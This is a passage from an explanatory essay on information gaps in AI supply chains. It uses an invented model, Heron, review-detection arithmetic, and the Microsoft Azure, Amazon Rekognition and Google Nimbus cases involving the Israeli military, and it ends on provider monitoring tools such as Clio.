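# Information gaps between AI providers, customers, reviewers and gatekeepers

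## Who knows what, and who decides, when an AI system changes hands?

In AI governance, an information gap exists when the party entitled to decide about an AI model lacks facts relevant to the decision. Such gaps are common because few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, so the rest get one from another organisation, often through an intermediary. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, regulate or compete with one another. Private deals do not appear in public documents, so the true network is larger.

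As the work of building and using AI spreads across several organisations, knowledge about it is divided among them. The company that knows a model's weaknesses rarely knows how buyers use it, and a body with the legal power to stop its use may know neither.

### One model, four organisations

Heron is an invented language model. The company that trains it and supplies it to others is the provider. The provider knows what data went into Heron, how it scored on tests and where it tends to fail. For instance, its engineers have noticed that Heron sometimes drops the word "unconfirmed" when it shortens a long report. But they do not know who will rely on those summaries, or for what. The provider can refuse to release Heron or to sell it to a particular buyer. It can also attach a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms restricting what a customer may do with the model. Heron's policy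 forbids using it to select people for surveillance.

A software firm, the integrator, licenses Heron and builds it into a product that searches and summarises case files. The integrator knows its own code and the promises in its sales contracts. It received a scorecard for Heron but not the test logs, so it has never heard about "unconfirmed". It also writes standing instructions that Heron receives before every request. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of such instructions, notes that each organisation in a chain can see only the instructions it added itself. The integrator may decline a sale, pick a different model or leave a feature switched off.

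A security agency buys the product and becomes the customer, the organisation that puts the model to use. It installs its own copy on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, including the provider's. The agency knows which files its analysts load, what they ask, and what happens to a person whose name appears in a summary. Six months later, some analysts start using the summaries to choose whom to watch, which breaks the provider's usage policy. The provider doesn't know this is happening, and the analysts don't know that Heron drops qualifiers. The agency could have refused to buy the product, and it can stop using it at any time. It can also deny outsiders access to its customer content, meaning the prompts, files and outputs it handles, but not records of how much it uses and pays for.

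A legislative committee oversees the agency. It is a reviewer, a body that examines a system or a decision and reports a judgement. The committee knows the law and what the agency's director tells it at hearings, but not what the summaries contain, because they are classified. It may refuse to endorse the programme, but that does not by itself stop the programme. If the agency needs the committee's approval to renew the contract, the committee is also a gatekeeper and holds decision authority, the recognised power to approve, refuse, change or stop a use of AI. The provider's release board and the agency's purchasing officer are gatekeepers too, at earlier points. These are roles rather than types of organisation, and one organisation can have several. Cen and colleagues, for example, list OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the operator of its own chatbot.

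Each transfer in this story is an opaque handoff, meaning that it leaves out facts the next decision-maker needs. This can happen without anyone lying. The provider condenses a test log into a scorecard, the integrator reduces the scorecard to a line in a brochure, and the director tells the committee that the model passed its provider's tests.

Three gaps result. The provider cannot observe how the agency uses Heron. The agency can evaluate Heron's behavior only by trying it out. The committee cannot examine the classified evidence, and a court hearing a complaint from someone under surveillance would face the same secrecy law.

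Real supply chains divide knowledge in much the same way, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of four regulatory systems. Developers know how their models fail but not how buyers will use them, while users know their own use but may not know about the failures. The firms in between adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically able than the developer.

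### How far each party can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, gave the limit of each party's view a name, the accountability horizon. It is the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but it may know nothing of the connections after that. Heron's provider knows the integrator and may know the agency's name. It would not know about a foreign police force that receives the agency's watch list. (*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses the phrase for something unrelated, a mathematical threshold of machine autonomy in groups of people and AI agents.)

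The horizon causes trouble for any law built on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act. Assessing a risk requires knowing both how a model was made and how it is used, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many chains no single party knows enough about both. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such chains. That goes too far for some faults, because a provider who knows nothing about the agency can still see that a summary without the word "unconfirmed" could mislead almost any reader. Their point about records is harder to dispute, because an organisation that does not know whom it will have to answer to cannot know which records to keep.

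### Withheld, never formed, or created by combination

Reed and colleagues take the standpoint of the regulated user at the end of the chain and distinguish three reasons why facts can be missing at a handoff.

Sometimes one party has the knowledge and withholds it. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely motive among suppliers. The agency also withholds information for security reasons, and the law may require it to. Heron's tendency to drop the word "unconfirmed" is recorded in a log that the provider does not share, for ordinary commercial reasons.

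In other cases, nobody has the information. Perhaps a third of the agency's reports are in a dialect on which neither the provider nor the integrator tested Heron. Somebody has to run that test, because no disclosure rule would help the agency when there are no results to disclose.

The remaining risks arise only when components are combined. Suppose Heron tidies the spelling of foreign names, which makes summaries easier to read, and the integrator's software merges files that carry the same name, which is sensible when the spellings are exact. Together, the two features can make two people appear as one suspect, even though each feature would pass its own test.

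*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. A moment of stress is recorded as a high-priority case with a formal report. Neumann and Singh object that audits mostly examine either the model alone or the finished application from outside. They accept that an outside test of the whole application can catch the bad outcome, but it does not explain it. The outcome may be enough for the agency, which is deciding whether to keep using a product, but the integrator has to repair the product and needs to know which parts interacted.

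### Moving the knowledge or moving the authority

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, studied the same mismatch inside firms and markets. Decisions improve when the person who makes them has the relevant knowledge, and they saw two ways to bring that about: move the knowledge to the person with the authority, or move the authority to the person with the knowledge. The choice depends on how hard the knowledge is to pass on. Prices and quantities are easy to pass on, but what they call specific knowledge, such as the quirks of one machine, is hard to.

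They count knowledge as transferred only if the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not transfer knowledge of physics. By that standard, the provider would not have informed the agency by sending it 4,000 pages of test logs. After a failure, it is often obvious that one short sentence would have prevented it, but to send that sentence in time, the sender has to know beforehand that it will matter. Without that foresight, the sender has to pass on a much larger body of facts, most of which nobody will ever use, and the effort of the transfer includes conveying all of them.

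The agency could move the authority by letting the provider, which knows where Heron fails, approve or veto each new use. But the provider also wants to sell licences and avoid scandal, so its interests differ from the agency's. Jensen and Meckling use the term "agency costs" for the losses from such differences and the expense of controlling them. In their model of a firm, handing a decision down the hierarchy towards the people with the knowledge reduces errors from poor information but raises agency costs. The best place for the decision is where moving it one step further would add as much in agency costs as it saved in losses from poor information, though some bad decisions remain even there.

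Authority can also be transferred in parts. Jensen and Meckling separate the right to propose and carry out a decision from the right to ratify it and monitor the result. The agency could keep choosing and running its uses of Heron while the provider ratified new categories of use and the committee monitored the results. Each would need a different subset of the facts to do its job.

Jensen and Meckling's theory fits AI supply chains imperfectly. A chief executive can reassign decisions within a firm, but Cobbe and colleagues observe that typically nobody controls a whole supply chain. In a market, the party with the best knowledge can buy the right to decide, but a legislature cannot sell its oversight powers. Jensen and Meckling also treat the transfer of knowledge as a matter of cost, whereas the obstacle to sharing classified files is a prohibition. Neither sharing knowledge nor reassigning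 decisions helps when nobody has yet discovered the relevant fact.

### Answering to a forum

Even if the committee gets the facts, the agency's accountability depends on what happens next. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the Heron case, the director reports to the committee, members challenge the report, and the committee approves or condemns what the agency did.

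Publishing information does not satisfy this definition. If the provider put its full test log on a website, Bovens would call that transparency, a useful precondition, because no particular body would have the job of reading it and asking questions. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself, though. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot punish it, so they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. A reviewer without decision authority can therefore have considerable influence if someone with that authority pays attention to the review.

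Supply chains make this arrangement harder to maintain. Bovens describes a problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a result. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that at every boundary between organisations, each side can blame the other. For example, the director can blame the integrator, who can in turn blame Heron.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) points out that the whole scheme assumes the actor who explains a system also controls it. When a customer uses a model on the provider's servers, the provider can change or retire the model while the customer is still responsible for it. Of four models that Facchini audited for bias in September 2025, only one was still available by the same route under the same name a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed. The agency avoids this problem because the air gap that hides its conduct from the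 provider also prevents the provider from changing the agency's copy of Heron.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose the committee investigates and finds no misuse. How reassured should it be? Let p be the probability of misuse before the review, and d the probability that the review would detect misuse if there were any. Assume also that the review never raises a false alarm. A clean finding can then come about in two ways. Either there was misuse and the review missed it, with probability p(1−d), or there was none, with probability 1−p. Together these make 1−pd, so the probability of misuse after a clean finding is

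p(1−d) / (1−pd).

Two reviews that find no misuse could give the committee identically worded reports. With p at 10%, a review that detects 90% of misuse lowers the probability to 1.1%, while one that detects 20% lowers it only to 8.2%.

Even a competent reviewer can have a detection rate of only 20%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an audit's chance of surfacing a fault as the product of the chances that the auditor can access the evidence, recognises the fault and gets the finding reported. The model's values are assumed rather than measured, but the multiplication shows how losses at each step combine. If the committee can access half of the relevant files, recognises 80% of the misuse in them and is able to report half of what it recognises, the detection rate d is 20%.

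Reviewers can sometimes measure d by planting a fault and counting how often they find it. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for checking whether models have an unfair advantage on published test questions, did this in simulation. With 200 questions from a mathematics benchmark and a planted advantage of ten points, 5% of audits detected the advantage under a strict rule for declaring a problem, compared with 96% under a looser rule.

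The detection rate also falls when the material under review grows but the reviewer's time does not. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use an equivalent formula for documents in which a checker can verify only some of the claims. They put two false claims in each unreliable document and checked five claims at random. When documents had ten claims, 22% of the unreliable ones passed, and when they had 80, 88% did. If a document was equally likely to be reliable or unreliable before the check, the probability that it was reliable after passing fell from 82% to 53%. A committee has the same problem if it reads the same small number of summaries every year while the agency produces more of them.

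Clean results can still be strong evidence, depending on how rare the fault is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at some rate with the hypothesis that the rate is half as high. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 test prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds on the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A few hundred well-chosen reports would probably settle whether Heron often drops "unconfirmed", but they would provide little evidence about a fault that appears once in 10,000 summaries.

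Kaur's calculation requires roughly independent trials, and a run of clean years should reassure the committee only if its reviews are roughly independent too. If five independent reviews each had a 20% chance of detecting continuing misuse, and all five were clean, a 10% probability of misuse would fall to 3.5%. But if the misuse is in files that the agency bars the committee from seeing every year, the fifth clean report provides no more evidence than the first.

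## What can a provider see once someone else runs its model?

Every prompt a customer sends to an AI model passes through somebody's computers, and whoever operates those computers can ordinarily read both the prompt and the answer. What a provider can learn about its customers therefore depends on who operates the computers and what the provider has promised not to read. Its power to alter the model or cut a customer off depends on the same arrangements, but doesn't always match what it can see. For example, a provider that is not allowed to read a customer's files may still be able to close the customer's account within minutes.

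### Seven ways to supply a model

The table shows what the usual commercial arrangements allow, though large customers often negotiate their own. Usage records include account names, dates, volumes and invoices.

| Route | Customer content | Usage records | Power to change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Visible, and normally stored with the user's account | Full, for each account | Immediate |
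| Provider's programming interface | Visible, and normally stored for a limited period | Full, for each paying account | Immediate |
| Interface that keeps no customer data | Passes through without leaving a stored copy | Full, for each paying account | Immediate |
| Another company's cloud | Normally visible only to the cloud company, if to anyone | Sales totals, plus whatever the cloud company agrees to share | Through the cloud company |
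| Integrator's product | Depends on where the integrator runs the model | The integrator's total, with its customers mixed together | Over the integrator, and so over all its customers at once |
| Air-gapped network | None | None, unless the customer reports them | None over the installed copy, except by asking or suing |
| Published weights | None | Download counts at best | None over copies that people already have |

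Even if the security agency's analysts used Heron, the invented model, through the provider's own app, the provider would see only part of their work. It would hold every report they pasted in and every summary they got back, but it would not know what they did next. The usage policy forbids choosing whom to watch, but a request to shorten forty reports looks the same whether it comes from an officer doing that or from an archivist.

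A programming interface lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. The provider knows which account pays for the requests, but not which employee made each one unless the software includes that information. Providers normally store the text for a while so that they can investigate abuse. Some customers with sensitive data negotiate an interface that stores no text. An automatic filter can still refuse a forbidden request as it arrives, but nobody can read the request later. If a journalist told Heron's provider in June that the agency had been misusing the model since January, the provider could count January's requests but not read them. That is a serious loss because this kind of misuse shows up mostly as a pattern over weeks.

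Intermediaries further limit what a provider can see. Many cloud companies, which rent out storage and computing power, also offer models that other firms trained. They run the model, deal with the customer and pay the model's provider its share. With an integrator, Heron's provider might see one busy account and be unable to tell the agency from a public library or an insurer that uses the same account. It would need the integrator's help to cut off only the agency, because cutting off the integrator would also cut off the library and the insurer.

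On an air-gapped network, the customer holds the whole model. The provider can prepare a corrected version of Heron, but someone at the agency has to carry it in and choose to install it. If the provider cancels the licence, the agency may be in breach of contract, but the software will keep working. The provider could build in an expiry date, though an agency that relies on the software in emergencies has good reason to refuse one. Anthropic's model Claude has run on classified government networks, which are similarly separate from the public internet.

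A provider sees even less after it publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. A licence can forbid using the model for surveillance, but the provider would not know whom to sue. About all it can do is decline to publish the next version.

Usage records are dull, but they deserve attention. Suppose the agency told Heron's provider that it would summarise 300 staff reports a day, but its account shows 40,000 requests a day, many of them at three in the morning. The provider cannot tell what the requests contain, but it has a reason to ask. The best-documented case of a provider investigating a military customer depended on such records. That case involves storage as well as AI, since large cloud companies sell the two together, and what the supplier can see of the customer raises the same questions for both.

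### Microsoft looks and finds nothing

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, rents out storage, computing power and AI services such as translation. Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. AP reporters Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) recalled in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

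Microsoft replied on 15 May 2025 in an unsigned blog post. It had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding, work that included interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents. Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Those terms require human oversight and access controls, and forbid uses that inflict harm in ways the law prohibits.

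Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its reviews therefore did not cover either. Biesecker and colleagues noted that Microsoft also did not name the outside firm or publish the firm's report, and would not say whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military.

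The allegations that followed the May statement concerned data on Microsoft's own servers, although a reader of the statement could reasonably have concluded that any undiscovered misuse was somewhere Microsoft could not see.

### A tip from outside

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* alleged that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Before that, the unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes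 in Gaza.

The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, the equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought services from Microsoft, so it was unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft's staff knew. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and a dedicated team of engineers, some of whom had served in the unit, then worked with it, at times daily. One intelligence source said that Microsoft's people were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" once a customer says it has run out of room for audio files. Microsoft told +972 Magazine that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls,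 that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days after publication, Microsoft announced a second review, to be conducted by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft called the allegations additional and precise, and said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

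### What the business records held

On 25 September, fifty days after the Guardian's article, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told employees that the company's review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that nobody had opened the ministry's customer content. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The evidence included the ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

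A provider cannot tell from such records whether a file is a recording. Dividing 11,500 terabytes by 200 million hours gives about 58 megabytes an hour, roughly the rate of an ordinary music file. The same space would hold about ten times as many hours if the army compressed speech as tightly as older mobile networks do, and far fewer if the files were video. A storage bill is evidence of surveillance only when combined with an account of what the customer was storing, and Microsoft got that account from the press. Smith acknowledged this, saying the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

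Microsoft gave its customer, the ministry, an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The summary does not include the ministry's reply, and Microsoft did not claim to have proved what the files contained. A provider that isn't allowed to look at a customer's files can still require an explanation as a condition of continued service, if its contract lets it suspend the service.

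### Why the second review succeeded

Microsoft says its policy was not to read customer content in investigations of this type, so the Covington review did not reach its findings by listening to calls. The review also did not depend on records created over the summer. Microsoft charges for storage, so when it announced in May that it had found no evidence, it almost certainly already held some relevant evidence in its billing records for the ministry's data in the Netherlands.

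One difference was that Covington knew where to look. The Israeli military had at least 635 active Azure subscriptions, according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator by the shareholder group Investor Advocates for Social Justice. A reviewer with only a general worry about the army has to decide which of them are suspicious, and a large military account is not suspicious in itself. Knowing the unit, the country and the type of file lets the reviewer go to the right invoices. Jensen and Meckling's point about knowledge applies here, because those details fit in a short sentence but somebody had to know that they mattered.

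That cannot be the full explanation, because the Associated Press had linked Azure to mass surveillance months earlier. Microsoft could have listed its largest military storage accounts and asked what they were for without a leak.

The two reviews also reported on different questions. Microsoft's headline finding in May was about targeting and harming people in Gaza, while the Guardian's central allegation was about storing civilians' calls. A reviewer looking for a link to an airstrike could overlook a large archive of audio. But Microsoft also said in May that it had found no breach of its terms, which by its own account prohibited mass surveillance. If the reviewers did not check for surveillance, the company's assurance covered more than they had examined.

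The May review also relied on interviews, and the employees who knew the most may have been the least free to talk. Some had served in Unit 8200, and some may have held Israeli security clearances. Old emails and invoices are not affected by what their authors are willing to tell an investigator now. Consistent with this explanation, Microsoft sent a team to Israel in 2026 to examine, among other things, how reliably its local branch had reported to headquarters, and later that year it promised to reconsider how it manages employees' foreign clearances. But its published statements do not accuse anyone of misleading the May reviewers.

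The tip and the choice of records probably both helped. The tip led Covington to the right accounts, and the records let it check the tip without relying on anyone's candour. Until Microsoft releases both full reports, outsiders can only guess how much each contributed. Either way, the May review was unlikely to detect this misuse, so its clean finding should have reassured people very little.

### What the cut-off achieved

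Disabling the services had a modest practical effect. In The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, military officials said Unit 8200 had backed up its data before losing access and so lost none of it. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. In the AP story carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

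The army could also leave Azure. Microsoft cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, Microsoft lost its remaining view of the data by enforcing its terms. A provider is still entitled to stop taking part in a prohibited use, but its ban ends only its own involvement, and the surveillance can continue on another company's machines.

### The sequel in 2026

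Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left abruptly in May 2026 after four years, and the company had no successor ready. *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, linked his departure directly to the visiting team's findings and reported that several other executives had been forced out. Microsoft confirmed only that Haimovich was stepping down. Ynet also reported that people at headquarters feared other customers were breaking the terms, and that the local branch either knew or was deliberately ignoring it.

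If that account is right, Microsoft had an information gap internally as well as with its customer. Headquarters had the authority to decide, but the branch dealt with the ministry, so some people at Microsoft could have known while others did not.

On 7 May a group of rights organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asked the company to publish its findings and to suspend business tied to serious abuses. After the news about Haimovich, EFF complained that the public had to infer the connection between the departure and the investigation.

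The final summary appeared in June. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft listed five follow-up steps:

- a stronger review before it signs national-security contracts
- a closer look at how it oversees security clearances outside the United States
- periodic re-examination of its policies when the work or the political situation changes
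- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a new channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

The last two steps are meant to draw out what staff already know, which makes sense if the May review failed partly because people did not speak up. But in 2025 Microsoft had fired four workers who took part in protests over its role in the war in Gaza, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice warned that the firings may deter employees from reporting human rights harms internally.

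The same filing faulted the June summary for leaving out the methodology, the specific findings and any deadlines. The complaint about methodology is a little harsh, since the summary does state that the investigation used Microsoft's business data and did not look at customer content. The complaint about findings is fair, because nobody outside Microsoft can tell which AI services the unit used, how much of the storage was in question, or which of the Guardian's claims the evidence failed to support. The investors also overstated the result when they wrote that the second review had found surveillance data in the cloud, since Microsoft had said that it found evidence supporting elements of the reporting.

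They propose that Microsoft report on how well its checks detect customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. A similar proposal received more than 26% of the vote in 2025. Shareholders are due to vote on the new proposal on 8 December 2026.

### A customer that told its supplier

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024, for analysis with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. The army department responsible ran Rolling Stone, a database of Palestinians' identity records, family details, work permits and checkpoint crossings. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, Amazon said its cloud business could not see its customers' workloads.

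That may well accurately describe what its engineers could see. But according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), a Turkish-language account of the investigation, military sources told the Guardian that the department had approached Amazon and said it wanted to analyse its large photo archive with Rekognition. If the sources are right, the customer had described the workload to Amazon, so Amazon did not need to inspect it. Much of what a supplier knows about a big customer comes from sales meetings and support requests, which a statement about technical visibility does not cover.

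The leaked documents do not establish how closely two faces had to match, whether a person checked the results, or whether Rekognition led to any particular arrest. According to the investors' filing, the army had used Azure to maintain the Rolling Stone system. Two cloud companies may therefore each have held part of the same operation without being able to see the other's part.

### Project Nimbus

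Microsoft could investigate and suspend a customer because it dealt with the ministry on standard commercial terms. Google expected much less freedom under Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that it won jointly with Amazon in 2021. The Intercept obtained an internal assessment that Google prepared about three months before winning the contract, and a report from after the award.

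Google's staff predicted that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how the Israeli government used its software. Google would not be allowed to restrict which services or information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that was legal under the law that applied to them. If a foreign authority asked for data, Google would have to notify Israel and resist the request. The later report added that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, that Google had little ability to withdraw, and that conflicts between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way that most favoured the customer.

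The assessment also describes a Classified Team inside Google. Its members would be Israeli nationals with security clearances. They would take part in training and drills with security agencies, and would receive information from the state that they could not share with the company. Google had no comparable arrangement with any other country at the time. This team creates an information gap inside the provider by design, because a member might learn that a use breaches Google's policy and be forbidden to tell the executive who could act on it.

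Before Google bid, its staff warned that the services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and recommended that the company seek further assurances. The Intercept could not establish whether Google ever got them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The Intercept had reported in 2022 that Google's full set of AI tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. Google also estimated that an Israeli cloud data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

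Google did not answer the outlet's detailed questions about its visibility and control. A spokesperson, Denise Duffy-Parkes, sent a statement from the year before, in which Google maintained that it had been very clear about the contract, its purpose and the policies that govern it, and that "nothing has changed." Google has long said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The internal papers partly fit that description, since they assign classified work to a separate contract. But they also show that Google expected unclassified work from the defence ministry and Shin Bet, and unclassified work can still affect people's lives.

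Google cites its acceptable use policy, which forbids violating other people's legal rights, as a safeguard. Its staff had rated the risk that Israel would breach the policy as relatively low, reasoning that a government should not be posting harmful content. They seem to have been thinking of viruses and obscene images rather than surveillance.

### Imposed by technology or accepted by contract?

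Some limits on what a provider can see are technical. When a model runs on a customer's own server with no outside connection, the provider can't monitor it, whatever promises or policies are in place, although the provider chose to sell the model in that form.

The Nimbus restrictions are mostly contractual. Microsoft and Google were selling the same government broadly similar services from data centres they ran themselves. Microsoft could match invoices to an allegation and switch off subscriptions, but Google expected that it would not be permitted to restrict what the government brought to its cloud. That difference came from the terms of the tender, which Google read before it signed, and not from the hardware.

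In Google's defence, a cloud provider that read its customers' files would soon lose most of its business. Hospitals and banks need the same privacy that the Israeli ministry had, and no government is likely to let a foreign company browse its records. If Google had refused the terms, another bidder might have accepted them. These are good reasons for a provider not to look at content, but weaker reasons for it to give up the power to act on what it learns by other means. If the Guardian's August 2025 allegations had been about Google's cloud, Google might have found matching invoices, as Microsoft did, and still been unable to suspend anything. Shortly after the award, reporters asked a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry whether the companies could ever terminate service. The lawyer replied that under the tender requirements "the answer is no."

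How tightly the contract binds is somewhat uncertain. The amended terms of use are confidential, the first assessment predates the award, and no public dispute has tested what Google could do if it objected. The papers show what Google expected but don't prove what it can do today.

What Google expected may still matter in court. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed parts of the documents, told The Intercept that an important legal question would be whether Google knew or should have known that its software was being used in atrocities. A company that foresaw the risk, and foresaw that it couldn't monitor it, would have trouble presenting its ignorance as accidental. The Asser Institute's interview note *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025) also quotes Castellanos-Jankiewicz as arguing that the arrangement defeats the purpose of due diligence, since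 the UN's voluntary principles for business expect companies to keep assessing their effects on human rights. No court has yet settled whether supplying software to an army can make a company complicit in what the army does.

A provider can best protect its ability to see how its model is used before it signs a contract, while it can still insist on usage reports, a right to ask questions and a right to suspend. Google's consultants gave their advice at that stage, and the first of Microsoft's five follow-up steps is to strengthen its own pre-contract review.

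## How can a provider check downstream use without reading customers' data?

A provider that has promised not to read its customers' files can still gather evidence about how they use its model. It can ask questions before the sale, write duties into the contract, have software summarise or score conversations, or let a few people look at the data. But the evidence helps little if the person who receives it cannot act on it.

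### Before the sale and in the contract

An AI provider can run "know your customer" checks, as banks must. Before licensing Heron, the provider would record the agency's identity, its stated purpose and the names of the people responsible. Its compliance staff would receive the answers and could refuse the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor computing power, calls such checks technically simple for a single provider, but a customer that one provider refuses can split its work among several others. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that a think tank has judged such checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules.

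Neither problem matters much with a security agency, whose identity is known. But its analysts started choosing whom to watch six months after the purchase, so the agency could have answered every question honestly at the sale. The stated purpose is still worth recording, because later usage records may contradict it.

An audit right lets the provider, or an inspector it appoints, examine the customer's records. An inspector at the agency could compare a sample of Heron's summaries with the decisions that followed. This comparison would be better evidence of purpose than anything in the software. But the inspector would see only the records the agency had kept and agreed to show, and would need a security clearance for the classified ones. After the audit, the provider could suspend the agency's access if the contract allowed it.

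The contract can also require the customer to report incidents to the provider, which should work better for faults than for misuse. An analyst who notices that Heron dropped the word "unconfirmed" wants the provider to fix it, and can describe the fault without quoting the file. A manager who has told analysts to pick surveillance targets from the summaries has no reason to report that. The provider learns almost nothing from an absence of misuse reports, because self-reporting detects almost no misuse.

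Both clauses bind only the parties who sign them. Tillipman points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that when a military customer gets a model through an integrator, the rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts. Heron's provider might have the right to audit the integrator but no rights against the agency.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out how people use its model Claude without having employees read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers together, and a second model writes a title and short summary for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a last check removes any summary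 that still contains private information. An analyst might see that many people ask for help with cancer immunology research without seeing who they are.

Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When the researchers tested it on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right category.

When Anthropic looks for misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the last privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Designated employees may read conversations flagged as violations,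 not only summaries, and Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

Clio is more useful to a provider with millions of customers than to one worried about a single agency. Tamkin and colleagues note that it is not useful for finding rare events, such as one case of extreme misuse, and cannot show what people do after a conversation ends. Even Clio's safety runs leave out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data, a term that a security agency would probably ask for.

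Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions and received only categories and percentages. When a category revealed misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) specifies that the studies used no data from business accounts or from customers of the company's programming interface, so an organisation like the agency would not have appeared in them.

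Hiding the conversations also makes mistakes harder to find. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong, and a researcher who sees only the totals may conclude that problems are widespread. Clio's summaries can also leak private details, as *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of the system.

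### Flagging single conversations

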